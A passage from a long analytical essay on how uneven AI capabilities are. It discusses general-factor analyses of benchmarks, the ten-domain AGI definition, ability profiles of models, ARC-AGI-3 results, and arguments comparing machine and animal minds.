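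Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides specialisation. When he removed the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them became negative, with an average of −0.24. The arithmetic would produce roughly this average even if there were no trade-offs between abilities. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark requires negative ones elsewhere. With k equally weighted tests, the average correlation of the remainders is −1/(k − 1), or −0.25 for five. The pattern of individual pairs may still be meaningful, for instance by showing that scores on competition mathematics and hard science questions are more closely related than the general factor implies.

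### Epoch AI's general capability and "Claudiness"

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, ran a principal component analysis on a more varied collection of benchmarks, which included video, games and using a computer's desktop. The first component explains about half the variance, and all the listed weights are positive and of similar size. This share may be lower because the benchmarks are more varied. Epoch AI estimated missing scores from the most similar cases in the data, which could affect the correlations.

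A second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to benchmarks of office work and computer use, and negative weight to video and very hard mathematics. The post's author showed the weights to a colleague, who said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

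The organisation combines benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is needed because benchmarks wear out. A test that separated the models of 2023 may give every model of 2026 nearly full marks, so old and new models often have no useful test in common. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, though, their scores reveal how much harder the new one is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for model m on benchmark b:

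expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the scores, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

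For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an index of 150 should get 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Suppose another model also gets 59 per cent on WeirdML but only 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, which is the score expected of a model with an index of 140. Its index will fall between 140 and 150, and a reader who sees only the index will not know that the two results disagree.

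The formula gives each model a single capability value, so the existence of the index can't show that models have only one underlying capability. The evidence for a common factor is that this value reproduces the models' scores well across benchmarks, of which there are 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. If the abilities were unrelated, a single value would reproduce the scores with large errors.

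### Why the factor may not be g

Developers improve most abilities at once, so newer models are better at nearly everything. In a table that covers several years of releases, this alone would create a general factor, just as age would in a study that tests children of all ages. Krakauer found that release date explained between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance on each of his five benchmarks. If release date explains 60 per cent of the variance on two benchmarks, they will correlate at 0.6 even if nothing else connects them.

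Researchers can remove the trend by measuring how much better or worse each model does than its release date predicts. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, which still implies an average correlation of 0.71. In Zhu's data, date explained half the variance of the first factor. But developers release large and small models in the same month, so adjusting for date doesn't adjust for training budget. Zhu cites an analysis by Kearns that adjusted for scale instead. It used an earlier leaderboard, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the same as for human tests.

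Training data can explain correlations across domains only where its amount or quality differs between models. Developers train on overlapping text from the internet, but text identical in all the models can't produce a correlation, which depends on differences between them. A developer who collects twice as much text gets more law, history and algebra together, and the model may improve at all three without any of them helping the others. General improvements in training methods can have the same effect as they spread between laboratories, since models trained before and after one will differ on many benchmarks at once.

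Leaked test items can have a similar effect. Suppose that ten benchmarks would otherwise be uncorrelated, but half the models have seen the answers to all ten in training, which raises their scores by two standard deviations. The leak adds a variance of 1 to each benchmark's original variance of 1, so every pair now correlates at 0.5. Contamination doesn't always make a general factor look stronger, because when the answers to only one of several correlated benchmarks leak, its correlations with the others tend to fall. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely tell which of these has happened.

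The rows of such a table are also not independent cases. Many of the models on public leaderboards are slightly altered copies of a few originals, which is why Ilić and Gignac removed so many of them. Their results were much the same with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, so the copies did not create the factor. Distinct models also have common ancestors, as do the great apes at the top of the primate rankings. Zhu's 96 cases are configurations, so one model can appear several times with different settings for how long it reasons. This lack of independence makes the size of the correlations less certain than the number of rows suggests.

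The choice of benchmarks probably matters more. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from a single collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The three tests of factual knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or higher, so they were practically one test. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, memory span or speed. Current collections still mostly test mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and work with software tools. Epoch AI's page of benchmark correlations gives a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

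*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) examines a broader set of 31 benchmarks, including writing and tasks with images, on 49 leading models. It puts the benchmarks' "effective dimensionality" at about 7, where 1 would mean a single factor and 31 would mean no correlation. By the usual formula, 31 benchmarks would give a value of 7 if every pair correlated at about 0.33. Leading models also have similar overall ability, so differences in their strengths and weaknesses account for more of the variance. The general factor is therefore weakest among the models that people are most likely to choose between.

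### The reply from human g

Many of these objections apply to people too. Health and schooling raise scores on many mental tests together, and a child from a rich district may have better teachers in every subject. Psychologists don't usually conclude from this that the positive manifold is unreal. Anyone who rejects the general factor in machines because of a common cause such as money would seem to have a similar reason to reject it in people.

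The reply is right about the statistics. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, which summarises correlations, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes them. Models clearly have psychometric g, but whether they have psychological g is as open a question as it is for people. Thomson's overlapping processes or van der Maas's mutually reinforcing abilities could produce the correlations in models too. Ilić and Gignac are similarly cautious, and write of "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence because a model's scores may show what it has learned rather than how well it handles something new.

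The cause of these correlations matters for predicting what a developer's next model will be good at. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

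Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world and thinks that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence. It admits that training on such data could still transfer well. A better test would be a benchmark for something unusual that no developer has trained for. If models' scores on it followed the general factor, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

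### The same order on every test

In a deep world, a strong general factor still would not make any model even across domains. Suppose three models and an average adult take three tests marked out of 100, with the following invented results.

| | Competition mathematics | Programming | Everyday planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Model B | 60 | 65 | 22 |
| Model C | 80 | 80 | 24 |
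| Average adult | 10 | 10 | 90 |

Each pair of tests correlates at exactly 1 across the three models, so a single factor explains all the variance. Yet every model is far better than the adult at mathematics and programming and far worse at planning. If adults' scores have a standard deviation of 10 on each test and the ceiling is 3, all three models have a jaggedness index of 2.83 out of a possible 3.

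Progress can even widen the gap without weakening the factor. Model A is 30 points above the adult in mathematics and 70 below in planning, a difference of 100. Model C is 70 above and 66 below, a difference of 136. A correlation of 1 requires only that gains in the two scores keep a fixed ratio, such as two points in planning for every twenty in mathematics.

Z-scores calculated within the group hide this gap, as they did for Ana, Ben and Cara. The Epoch Capabilities Index hides it in a different way. If all models do badly on a benchmark that people find easy, the formula gives it a high difficulty, and the models' capability scores need not change.

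A strong factor does imply that models have similar profiles. If one or two numbers nearly determine a model's scores, two models with the same numbers must have almost the same strengths and weaknesses. Current systems do seem to have largely similar profiles. How uneven those profiles are by human standards depends on the last row of the table, which factor analyses of models don't include.

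## AI systems measured against people

To fill in that last row, researchers need tests with scores for both models and people. The attempts since late 2025 either cover many domains without human scores or have human scores for only a couple of tests.

### The ten domains

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities based partly on John Carroll's reanalysis of older data, but left out physical abilities such as touch and movement. An examiner awards up to 10 points in each of ten domains, divided among narrower skills. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth 2 points each.

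| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts and common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information briefly | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
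| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Neither model got any points for storing new memories, such as the name of somebody met the day before. For retrieval, both got 4 of the 6 points for fluency but none of the 4 for avoiding made-up answers. GPT-5 got 7 points for reasoning, including full marks for deduction, planning and inferring what people think. It got none for adaptation, which can be tested by asking somebody to sort cards by an unstated rule and telling them only whether each choice is right.

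Some of the low scores have little to do with thinking. GPT-4 was scored as unable to see or hear, so it lost all 20 points for visual and auditory processing and 8 of the 10 for working memory. Those 28 points are part of the 73 it lost in total. The systems also scored only 3 out of 10 for speed, although they write faster than anyone can type. Reading, writing and calculating quickly earn one point each, and the other seven points are for tasks such as reacting to a signal or moving a pointer.

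GPT-5's total score is more than twice GPT-4's, but its profile is no flatter. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points. GPT-5 gained 7 points in reasoning, 6 each in mathematics and hearing, and none in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. In the three domains closest to school learning (knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics), the share of available points rose from 60 to 97 per cent. In the other seven it rose from 13 to 40 per cent, so the gap widened from 47 to 57 percentage points. The school domains have almost reached the maximum, so nearly all further progress on this scale has to come from the weaker domains and will make the profile look flatter.

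The maximum also hides how far a model exceeds people, since a model that knows more than any person still can't get more than 10 for knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues say 100 points represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested. They report no scores for real people, whose profiles would be uneven too. Their scores therefore show where a model falls short of an ideal educated adult, but they can't be converted into the jaggedness index, which requires a human average and standard deviation for each test.

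There seems to be no official score for a model newer than GPT-5. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses their original table. It divides the domains into crystallised abilities, which depend on what one has learned, and fluid abilities, which one uses on new problems. GPT-5 has all 20 points for reading, writing and mathematics, which the paper counts as crystallised, but 11 of 20 for reasoning and working memory, which it counts as fluid.

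The framework specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone could score a newer model by hand, though two graders might disagree. Adam Khoja, who helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, has forecast a 50 per cent chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect most of the remaining progress to need only ordinary research and engineering.

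### Averages and workarounds

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of competing definitions of AGI, credits the framework by Hendrycks and colleagues with using domains that psychologists had settled on before anybody applied them to AI. A developer therefore can't pass by choosing a convenient subset after seeing the results. But Hendrycks and colleagues still chose how to adapt the tests to machines and how much each domain should count. The audit also points out that the framework checks whether a system covers all the domains, but not whether its skills carry over to new conditions.

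*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to a simple average because strong domains can hide weak ones. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with a total of 90 and a zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

An alternative, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Any zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5 would get 0 instead of 57. This reflects the idea that a missing ability can cripple a system, but small grading decisions affect it too much. A single point for memory storage would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 49 per cent of the maximum, while the ordinary average would only rise from 57 to 58.

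Comparisons with people also depend on whether a system may use one ability to make up for another. Developers compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory by putting whole collections of documents into its prompt, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, partly because an ever longer prompt becomes expensive and unwieldy over weeks of work. An employer may care only that the work gets done, but such workarounds don't remove the underlying weakness, just as keeping a diary doesn't cure amnesia. Somebody who wants to know what the model itself can do has to test it without these aids.

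### Six systems with similar profiles

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) used existing benchmarks to estimate the ability profiles of six models from Google and OpenAI. Two LLMs first rated, from 0 to 5, how much each of about 19,500 test items required each of 18 abilities. Prunty and colleagues dropped two abilities on which the LLMs' ratings disagreed, then merged abilities that tended to be required by the same items, which left eight.

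They then estimated each model's abilities from the items it got right and wrong. If a model has ability c and an item demands d, the margin is m = c − d. For an item that needs K abilities, they combine the margins as

z = α − log[(1/K) × Σ e^(−m)],

where α is a constant shared by all the models, and the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This rule gives extra weight to the weakest ability. Suppose that α is 0 and an item needs two abilities, with margins of 3 and −1. A plain average of the margins would give a 73 per cent chance of success, and the weaker ability alone would give 27 per cent. Their rule gives 42 per cent. It resembles process overlap theory, in which a weak general process acts as a bottleneck.

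| Ability | Average level of the six models | Correct answers on items that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 5.6 | 59% |
| Social cognition | 4.1 | 65% |
| Language | 4.0 | 59% |
| Information integration and control | 3.7 | 59% |
| Episodic memory (memory for events) | 3.2 | 56% |
| Action planning and simulation | 2.0 | 57% |
| Instrumental reasoning (causes and the use of objects) | 1.2 | 57% |
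| Object permanence (tracking things out of sight) | 0.3 | 46% |

The six profiles have similar shapes but different levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest average, 3.7, and the four weakest models average between about 2.6 and 2.9. That difference of about one unit is small compared with the five units between the models' best and worst abilities. The main exception to the similar shape is planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 and the next best model only 2.37. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro was relatively weak at instrumental reasoning and object permanence.

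This fits the strong general factor across models, but it doesn't show how uneven the models are by human standards. Prunty and colleagues have not tested people yet, and they don't assume that level 4 means the same for working memory as for social cognition. If the raters had rated every demand for factual knowledge two levels too high, all six models would appear about two units better at it, and their profiles would look just as similar to one another. Comparing two models on the same ability is safer because such a mistake affects both equally.

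In the right-hand column, the models got nearly the same share of items right whether the items needed factual knowledge or instrumental reasoning, because almost every item needed both. The large difference in estimated ability therefore depends on which items the models failed and on the formula, which is another reason for caution. Prunty and colleagues chose the version of the formula that best recovered the known abilities of 20 simulated systems. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that real models fail in the way the formula assumes. The items were also mostly text, so the results provide little evidence about vision, long tasks or tool use.

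For the workplace comparison, 410 employees in six kinds of job chose the five abilities that mattered most for each of their main activities and divided 100 points among them. Planning, language and several kinds of memory got the most weight in nearly every activity. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest suitability score of the six models for all 18 activities, from analysing data to building rapport. For choosing between these models, overall level of ability mattered much more than how evenly ability was spread across domains. The scores only rank the models, so the best of the six might still be unable to do the job.

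### Abilities missing from the training data

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) try to explain which abilities are weak in AI models. These models learn mostly from what people have written and made, which records the results of thinking but seldom the thinking itself. Mineault and colleagues argue that models are unreliable at abilities that leave few traces in such data, which they call "cognitive dark matter". They list metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, forming new explanations, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

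The main example from Mineault and colleagues is a small programming task. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro to write a web page for practising three chess positions, each with a checkmate in one move. None of the models could do it reliably in ten attempts. The code for showing the board and moving the pieces was sophisticated, but many of the positions were illegal. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. In longer sessions, Claude Code (a programming agent) kept repeating the same approach after the researchers told it about the errors, although it could have checked the positions with a chess library it had already loaded. The researchers see this as a failure of metacognition and flexibility. They expect developers to fix this particular fault, as happened with "strawberry".

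One survey looked at the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI used to present three models in late 2025. It sorted them using an earlier classification that divides abilities into three tiers, from those that AI has mastered to those it has "rarely explored". Almost none of the benchmarks tested the rarely explored abilities. This is partly true by definition, since an ability that many benchmarks tested would not count as rarely explored. But the result still shows that developers can report rising scores without learning much about flexibility or social reasoning.

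The evidence for individual items on the list varies. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage supports including lifelong learning, and its zero for adaptation supports including flexibility. Social reasoning is more doubtful, because GPT-5 got full marks for inferring what others think, and social cognition was the second-best ability of the models that Prunty and colleagues tested. But they warn that a model may pass such tests because it has seen similar ones in training, so high scores on familiar stories don't prove that it could follow what is going on in an office.

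Mineault and colleagues compare models with people on long tasks more quantitatively. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length defined as the working time a skilled person needs. If the risk of a fatal mistake is constant throughout a task, the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time should be 0.32 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) times the length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The actual ratio has been about 0.2 since GPT-4, and Mineault and colleagues put it at 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer. If tasks were ten times as long as those completed half the time, models would succeed about 4 per cent of the time and people about 20 per cent, according to Mineault and colleagues' curves.

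From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos, the length of tasks that models complete half the time grew from about 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the ratio hardly changed. (METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.) Mineault and colleagues infer that models now make fewer mistakes per step but have not become much better at noticing and recovering from them.

The human ratio may exaggerate how well people recover, because it pools people of different skill. Suppose half the participants have an even chance of finishing a ten-minute task, the other half have an even chance of finishing a ten-hour one, and nobody ever recovers from a mistake. Each person's ratio is then 0.32, but the group's is 0.16, because only the more skilled half still succeeds on long tasks. To measure how well people recover, researchers would have to test the same people on tasks of different lengths.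 The human curve is also based on only two measured points.

Mineault and colleagues propose filling the gaps with data on how people think, such as eye movements, spoken commentary and brain recordings. They suggest collecting about 500 hours of it first, to see whether training on it helps.

### A worked example with two Gemini models

Morris and colleagues defined their jaggedness index as the standard deviation of a system's clipped z-scores, and illustrated it with two tests that have published human scores. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, open only to students who did well in an earlier round. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees how a hidden rule changes a few small coloured grids and has to apply it to a new one.

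| | Human average (SD) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, out of 15 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Average z-score | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tests, the index is half the gap between the z-scores. If the two tests correlated at 0.3 among people, the difference between one person's z-scores would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.7), or 1.18. About 1 per cent of people would then have a gap at least as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, in either direction, and about 12 per cent would have one at least as large as Gemini 3 Pro's, which would put the newer model within the normal human range.

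However, the mathematics norms come from keen contestants, while the grid norms come from more ordinary adults. Suppose ordinary adults would average 1 out of 15 on AIME, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics score would then be 8.8 standard deviations above average, more than 8 standard deviations higher than its grid score, and no person would have such a gap. After clipping at 3, the two models' indices would be 2.01 and 1.26 instead of 1.50 and 0.91.

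Both tests also have a maximum score, which limits how jagged a very good model can appear. A perfect score corresponds to a z-score of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so any model that gets everything right has an index of 0.47, however much its abilities differ beyond what these tests can measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. If it had a perfect score on AIME, its index would be 0.51.

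Clipping has a similar effect. Suppose that each new model in a series improves by the same amount on each of three tests. The differences between the three scores stay the same from model to model, but the index changes when clipping is applied with a limit of 3.

| Raw z-scores | After clipping | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −5, −7 | −3, −3, −3 | 0 |
| 1, −1, −3 | 1, −1, −3 | 1.63 |
| 3, 1, −1 | 3, 1, −1 | 1.63 |
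| 5, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 0.94 |
| 7, 5, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 |

A researcher who looked only at the last column would conclude that AI started out smooth, became jagged and then became smooth again. A falling index is therefore convincing evidence of smoothing only if few of the scores have reached the upper limit. Reporting the lowest scores as well would help, since that limit can't cause them to rise.

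The published figures don't establish a trend in unevenness. The spread of the ten domain scores rose from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the index fell from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but the two comparisons use different models, tests and human standards. The lowest scores improved in both comparisons. GPT-4 had zeros in four of the ten domains and GPT-5 in one, and the weaker of Gemini's two results rose by one and a half standard deviations. Morris and colleagues expect AI to remain jagged, though they accept that a sufficiently advanced system might find and remove its own weaknesses.

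### Weaknesses that closed and weaknesses that remain

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, shows how quickly a large gap can close. It consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the goal and what each action does. People can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the games combine novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and so test much of what the older models lacked.

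| Date in 2026 | Best result at the time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The last two rows describe the same model on the same day, playing through different harnesses. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it works the same way for all of them. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use features designed by its own developer, in this case OpenAI's tools for managing context. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long game produces a long record of screens and moves, so there has to be a way to choose which parts to keep.

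OpenAI says Astra has "saturated" the test, but it scored well below the maximum on the Standard harness. The 37-point difference between the two harnesses suggests that many of its remaining failures on the Standard one came from losing track of the game, not from failing to work out the rules. On the strict view of Hendrycks and colleagues, the better harness may partly hide a weakness in memory. But human players can use whatever memory they have, and a customer who buys access to Astra can use OpenAI's tools too. The Standard score is better for comparing models, while the other is closer to what a user could achieve.

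Neither figure shows how even Astra is across domains. ARC Prize designs its tests around things that people find easy and models find hard, so they measure models where they are weak. When developers fix one weakness, the foundation looks for another. Gemini's scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 41 to 75 to 98 per cent in successive versions, yet ARC Prize could still write a new test on which the best model scored under 1 per cent. The foundation could no longer write such tests if models had become as even as people. Writing them may be getting harder, but scores on the old tests can't show that.

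In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault and colleagues use the ARC-AGI tests as evidence that models lack flexibility and suggest that data on human thought processes could supply it. Scores on the newest version rose from almost nothing to over 60 per cent in six months, and there is no sign that developers needed brain recordings. This progress counts against reading the paper as a claim that such data are necessary, though the models may have become good at this kind of game without becoming more flexible in general.

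Other weaknesses have lasted longer. In the tests of impossible requests described earlier, the best model declined only about half of the requests, and most of the models available in July 2026 did worse than people on questions like the one about the car wash. Nobody seems to have published a score for the newest models on long-term memory storage, the only domain in which GPT-5 scored zero.

### Consultants and research agents

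Uneven ability matters at work because people have to decide when to rely on a model. The 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues on the "jagged technological frontier" describes an experiment in which some management consultants used GPT-4 and others did not. On tasks within the model's abilities, such as developing ideas for a new product, the consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results. On a task that required combining figures from a spreadsheet with remarks from interviews, they were more likely than the others to reach the wrong conclusion.

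According to Morris and colleagues' summary of the finding, people couldn't tell from how difficult a task seemed whether AI could do it. A convincing answer from the model could therefore make the consultants' own work worse. But the researchers deliberately looked for a task just beyond GPT-4's abilities, so the experiment shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and what AI can do has changed since.

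Morris and colleagues suggest that very jagged systems will tend to complement human workers, who can do the parts of a job that the system fails at. A smoother system might do little to employment at first, then replace people quickly once it became cheaper than they are. They offer this as a hypothesis, and it depends on whether an employer can separate the parts of a job. If a single decision involves both something the model does well and something it does badly, a person has to check everything.

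*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports an example of uneven ability in AI agents. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of the papers the agents produced. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

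A few years earlier, the engineering alone would have been beyond any AI system, so the agents' profile of abilities had clearly risen. They still seemed to lack the judgement to turn working experiments into a paper worth publishing. However, two papers are a very small sample, and many human papers fail too. NeurIPS rejects roughly three-quarters of its submissions, so two chosen at random would both be rejected more than half the time. The judges had also answered the same questions, which made them well informed but perhaps harder to please. A fairer comparison would mix the agents' papers with papers by people on the same questions and have reviewers judge them without knowing which were which.

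## Whether the comparison supports expecting uneven machines

Current AI systems are plainly uneven, and we can see this without comparing them to people or animals. The comparison matters more for systems that nobody has built yet. Writers who make it rely on at least three arguments, which they often fail to separate. For example, Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that "every intelligent system, humans included, has blind spots", and add that these depend on the system's cognitive structure and evolutionary history. A reader could take that as proof that uneven minds are possible, as a survey of the minds we know, or as an explanation of why those minds are uneven.

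### Three arguments

The counterexample argument concerns what is possible.

1. If a law required intelligence to be even across domains, no intelligent mind would be uneven.
2. Some intelligent minds are uneven.
3. So there is no such law.

The base-rate argument extrapolates from known minds to new ones.

1. The minds we know are uneven.
2. Machine minds will probably resemble them in this respect.
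3. So machine minds will probably be uneven.

The mechanism argument appeals to causes.

1. A mind becomes good at whatever the process that shaped it rewarded.
2. Different processes shape machines and people.
3. So machines will have different strengths from people, and will look uneven by human standards.

The counterexample argument is valid, and either Clark's nutcracker or an ordinary person's test scores are enough to support its second premise. Savants are riskier examples, because someone could reply that intelligence must be even only in minds that develop without injury or disability. But the argument's conclusion is only that uneven intelligence is possible, so it is useful mainly against people who infer from one absurd answer that a system can't be intelligent.

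### How many kinds of mind we have seen

The base-rate argument seems to rest on thousands of species. Suppose we start by treating every possible frequency of uneven minds as equally likely, then observe n kinds of mind, all uneven. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that the next kind will be uneven is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With 1,000 independent cases, that is 99.9 per cent.

Species aren't independent cases, however, because they share ancestors and natural selection shaped all of them. If they amount to a single case, the probability falls to 67 per cent. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* mentions a possible second case, the octopus, whose nervous system is organised very differently from ours. With two cases, the probability is 75 per cent. But octopuses, unlike language models, also had to survive and reproduce. Karpathy, in *The space of minds*,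 describes animal intelligence as "only a single point (or a little cloud)" among the intelligences that could exist. If he is right, Laplace's rule doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes that the next case comes from the same population as the earlier ones.

The positive manifold weakens the argument further, because unevenness in people is mostly moderate. If two tests correlate at 0.3, only about one person in 10,000 scores at least two standard deviations above average on one and at least two below average on the other. With no correlation, about one in 1,000 would. If we judged by people, we would expect moderate unevenness in machines too, and a machine that outdoes experts at programming but fails at a simple errand should surprise us.

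Earlier AI models are a better guide to the next one. They are uneven too, and although they share data and training methods, the next model will probably share these as well. This version of the argument is fairly convincing for the near future, but it doesn't rely on evidence from people or animals.

### Animals and ghosts

The mechanism argument depends on how machines and animals come to be the way they are. Karpathy wrote *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) in response to an interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who thinks AI researchers should take animals as their model. Sutton objects that LLMs begin by imitating human documents, whereas animals learn from their own experience.

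Karpathy replied that evolution has already built a great deal into a newborn animal. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it could never learn so fast by twitching its muscles at random and keeping whatever worked. AI developers can't rerun evolution, so they give a model a starting point by training it on text from the internet, then train it on tasks. Karpathy called the first stage "our crappy evolution" and the resulting systems "ghosts", meaning imperfect replicas of people made from what people have written. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes an interview in which he said that "we're starting off at a different point almost" in the space of intelligences.

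This supports the second premise, but imitation also makes machines more like us. A model that learns from human text can acquire human weaknesses, such as the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Weaknesses that it shares with the average person don't count as jaggedness when humans are the baseline. So the argument gives most reason to expect differences in areas where people leave little text and in areas where later training rewards something that human life does not. Mineault and colleagues locate the "missing training signal" in the first of these.

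Karpathy left open whether further training will make ghosts more like animals or the two will stay as different as planes and birds. The comparison to planes and birds also shows a gap in the argument, since engineering and evolution both produced flight. Different processes can produce the same ability, so the argument also needs the premise that training in one domain doesn't improve all the others equally.

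That premise requires less than it may seem to. Suppose training raises a model's score by 10 points in programming and by 10t points in giving practical advice, where t measures transfer. If the model was already better at programming, the gap widens by 10(1 − t) points, which is 7 points when t is 0.3 and 2 points when t is 0.8. Only complete transfer would keep the gap constant. A developer could instead train the model equally in both domains, even on a fixed budget, as the discussion of Shu and Wei's theorem showed. How uneven a model becomes therefore depends on how much transfer there is and on what the developer chooses to train.

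Evidence on transfer between domains is mixed. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model only on mathematics. Copies trained with reinforcement learning also improved at other kinds of task, while those trained on worked solutions often got worse at them. The team also examined more than 20 published reasoning models, and most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere.

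### Rewards that a computer can check

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy proposes a way to predict where machines should be most capable. In the 1980s, the best way to predict which jobs computers would take over was to ask whether somebody could write down the exact steps. Now, he argues, the best way is to ask whether a computer can check the result, because a model can then practise. To practise, the model must be able to start again, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each one. Skills without such rewards have to come from imitation or transfer.

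In his essay *The Jagged Star*, Maconochie, who says he is not an AI scientist, usefully contrasts writing code that passes a test with knowing when to tell a client to cancel a project. If an attempt at the code takes a minute, a thousand computers can make 1.44 million attempts in a day. It may take years to learn whether the decision to cancel was right, and even then nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise.

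Karpathy offers an explanation rather than a measurement, and some well-known failures don't fit it. A one-line program can count the letters in "strawberry" and generate as many similar questions as a developer wants, yet models got the question wrong for a long time. They also failed at comparing 9.11 with 9.9, which is just as easy to check. In his Sequoia talk, Karpathy added a second condition, that laboratories must care enough about a task to train for it. They care about code because it is valuable.

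The LLM-written summary of that talk turned the idea into a rough formula that multiplies verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. Taken literally, this conflicts with the talk's example of chess. Chess has very little economic value for a general chatbot, so the formula should give a low result, but GPT-4 improved at it a lot. The two-part version in the talk explains the chess example better, because somebody at OpenAI evidently cared enough to add the games.

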